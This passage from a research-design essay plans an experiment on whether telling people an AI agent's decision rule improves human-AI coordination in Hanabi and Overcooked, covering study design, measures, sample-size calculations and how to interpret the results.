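Testing each person both with and without the rule isn't worth the saving here, because people can't go back to not knowing a rule they have read. Researchers would have to test people without the rule first, which mixes its effect with practice, or use a different agent for the second condition. Hu and Sadigh used different agents, and people could carry a convention from one agent into a game with the other. Suppose this lowers scores by 6 points when people play the unexplained agent second. If the order is random, about half of them do, so the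 average score without the rule falls by 3 points, and the rule appears to add 3 points even if it has no effect.

Random order doesn't always balance practice in a small sample, either. If a coin toss decides the order for each of ten people, there is a 34% chance that at least seven of them start with the same condition.

Separate groups avoid both problems but need many more people. Silva and colleagues had 286 people answer questions using a virtual agent's advice, which came with one of seven kinds of explanation or none. The groups differed significantly in how explainable they rated the agent, but not in accuracy. With about 36 people per group, a comparison of two groups could reliably detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, so the accuracy result doesn't show that the explanations were equally useful.

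### What to measure

Before playing, everyone would predict the agent's next move in 20 positions from games they hadn't watched, without finding out whether they were right. Some positions should fall outside the rule and others should be exceptions to it, so that people can't get every answer by repeating the text. Unlike in the Minecraft studies, the same people would then play with the agent, so the researchers could check whether those who understand it better also score better with it.

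Participants should also say how confident they are, but the researchers should analyse this separately. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations of energy forecasts raised confidence without improving accuracy, and a control showed that the extra confidence came from the presence of text rather than its content. The judges were language models, so the study illustrates what to check for but doesn't show how people would react.

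The researchers should report team scores both with and without the rule that a third mistake wipes out all the points. Otherwise readers can't tell whether people played better throughout or only avoided losing everything.

**Miscoordination.** *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) counts collisions between people and agents per soup delivered in Overcooked. A decisive experiment should also report the raw count, because the ratio can fall simply because a team delivers more soups. For example, 12 collisions are 3 per delivery with four soups but 2 with six. In Hanabi, the closest measure is the share of attempted plays that fail, counted separately for each partner. Telling people how the agent responds to hints should mainly reduce the agent's failed plays, because people can give it better hints. If the person's failed plays also fall, people have probably worked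 out what the agent's hints mean.

A decisive experiment would measure each partner's share of the work, because that share can change while the team's score stays constant. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) analysed 23 people who each played 20 rounds of Overcooked with the same learned agent in a cramped kitchen. Team scores didn't change significantly over time, but the people delivered a growing share of the soups. In a parallel study, pairs of people steadily improved their scores. McDonald and Gonzalez think that the people playing with the agent probably kept learning, but that their scores didn't rise because the agent could do most of the task alone. They present the study as a demonstration of their software, and none of the participants read the agent's rules.

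Researchers should count every job, not only deliveries, because the change may have been a swap of roles. Each soup involves five jobs: adding each of three onions, fetching a plate and delivering the soup. If a pair makes six soups and the human fetches every plate and makes every delivery, the human has done only 12 of the 30 jobs, or 40%.

In Hanabi, researchers should count how many cards each partner plays successfully. A person who knows the agent's rule might get the agent to play more cards while playing fewer themselves, and the shared score wouldn't show the difference.

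The usual questionnaire for measuring workload is the NASA-TLX, which asks people to rate things like mental demand and effort. Fernandes and Sardinha gave it to their Overcooked players after every round. Timing each move would also be useful, since people may not notice or remember a few extra seconds of thought.

### Changing the game at the end

After five ordinary games, each pair would play two from unusual starting positions, for example with every stack already at 3 and only two hint tokens left. The frozen agent could play these without retraining, which avoids the risk that retraining would change its habits. An Overcooked version of the experiment could use a new kitchen.

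The researchers would need to measure the rule's fidelity in these positions beforehand, since it may be lower than in ordinary games.

People would play the first of these games without the text and see the text again before the second, because a benefit may last only while they have the explanation in front of them. *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024) reports that, in an image-classification experiment, explanations considerably improved people's performance while they worked with the AI but had no notable benefit for long-term knowledge transfer.

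If people do badly in the first game and recover in the second, they had probably forgotten the rule. If they do badly in both, they may not know how to apply it to the new positions. The groups with no text would show how much of any recovery came from practice.

### How many people it would take

To compare the average scores of two groups, researchers need roughly

n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ² / δ²

people in each group. Here δ is the smallest difference they want to detect and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. For the usual 5% two-sided test, z₁ is 1.96. For 80% power, which means that a real difference of size δ would come out significant in four experiments out of five, z₂ is 0.84. The formula then becomes n ≈ 15.7σ²/δ².

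The standard errors in Hu and Sadigh's experiment imply a standard deviation of about 8.7 points.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| 3 points | About 130 |
| 5 points | About 50 |
| 11 points | About 10 |

Ten people were therefore just about enough to detect a gain as large as the one Hu and Sadigh reported. But small experiments often overestimate effects, so it would be safer to plan for a gain of 3 points.

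These figures are approximate because the standard deviation comes from only 20 games. It could plausibly be from 6.6 to 12.9, which would put the group size for a 3-point gain between about 75 and 290. Many Hanabi games also score zero, which the formula does not account for. If the whole gain came from losing fewer games, a 3-point gain would mean that the share of games lost fell by about 15 percentage points. Detecting a fall from 60% to 45% by counting lost games would take about 170 people per group. The researchers should use the pilot games to improve the estimate.

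By the same formula, an experiment with 38 people in three groups of about 13 can reliably detect only differences of about 1.1 standard deviations or more between two groups. For the Overcooked scores that Fernandes and Sardinha collected, that is about 23 points, which is more than one soup is worth. They calculated a similar threshold, 1.12 standard deviations, for comparing text with speech.

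Testing whether watching reduces the benefit of the rule takes more people, because it compares two differences. Detecting a 3-point change in the benefit takes twice as many, or about 264 per group. Averaging each person's five ordinary games would reduce that number. If scores from the same person correlate at 0.3, the average has 44% of the variance of a single game, and about 116 people per group would be enough. The researchers should still report the first game separately, since a rule should help most there.

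The experiment would need six groups of 132, or 792 people. Silva and colleagues paid participants $5 for about 25 minutes, or $12 an hour. At that rate, payments for sessions of two and a half hours would total about $24,000. Adding both extra texts after ten games of watching would require two more groups, or another 264 people.

### How to read the results

The researchers should write down what each result would mean before collecting any data, so they can't choose the most flattering comparison afterwards.

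| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The true rule beats the control text after one game, and beats no text after both one game and ten | Sharing rules helps, even when people have watched for a long time |
| The true rule beats the control text and no text after one game, but adds nothing after ten | The rule saves time, but observation can replace it |
| Ten games without the rule beat one game with it, and the rule adds nothing after ten | Observation is better when there is time for it |
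| The true rule and the control text do equally well, and both beat no text | Any added text helps, whatever it says |
| The inaccurate rule does worse than no text | People follow what they read, so a wrong rule can be harmful |

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two groups did equally well. Shymanski and colleagues therefore chose a margin too small to matter and tested whether the difference between groups fell within it. With 132 people per group and a margin of 3 points, a test based on a single Hanabi game would have about a 75% chance of showing equivalence if the true difference were zero.

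The true rule could also improve prediction without improving the score, and the other measures might then help explain why. Longer thinking times would suggest that the rule was hard to use during play, while unchanged hints would suggest that people understood the agent but didn't act on what they knew. If the agent played more cards successfully and the person played fewer, the rule would have changed how the pair worked without raising their score.
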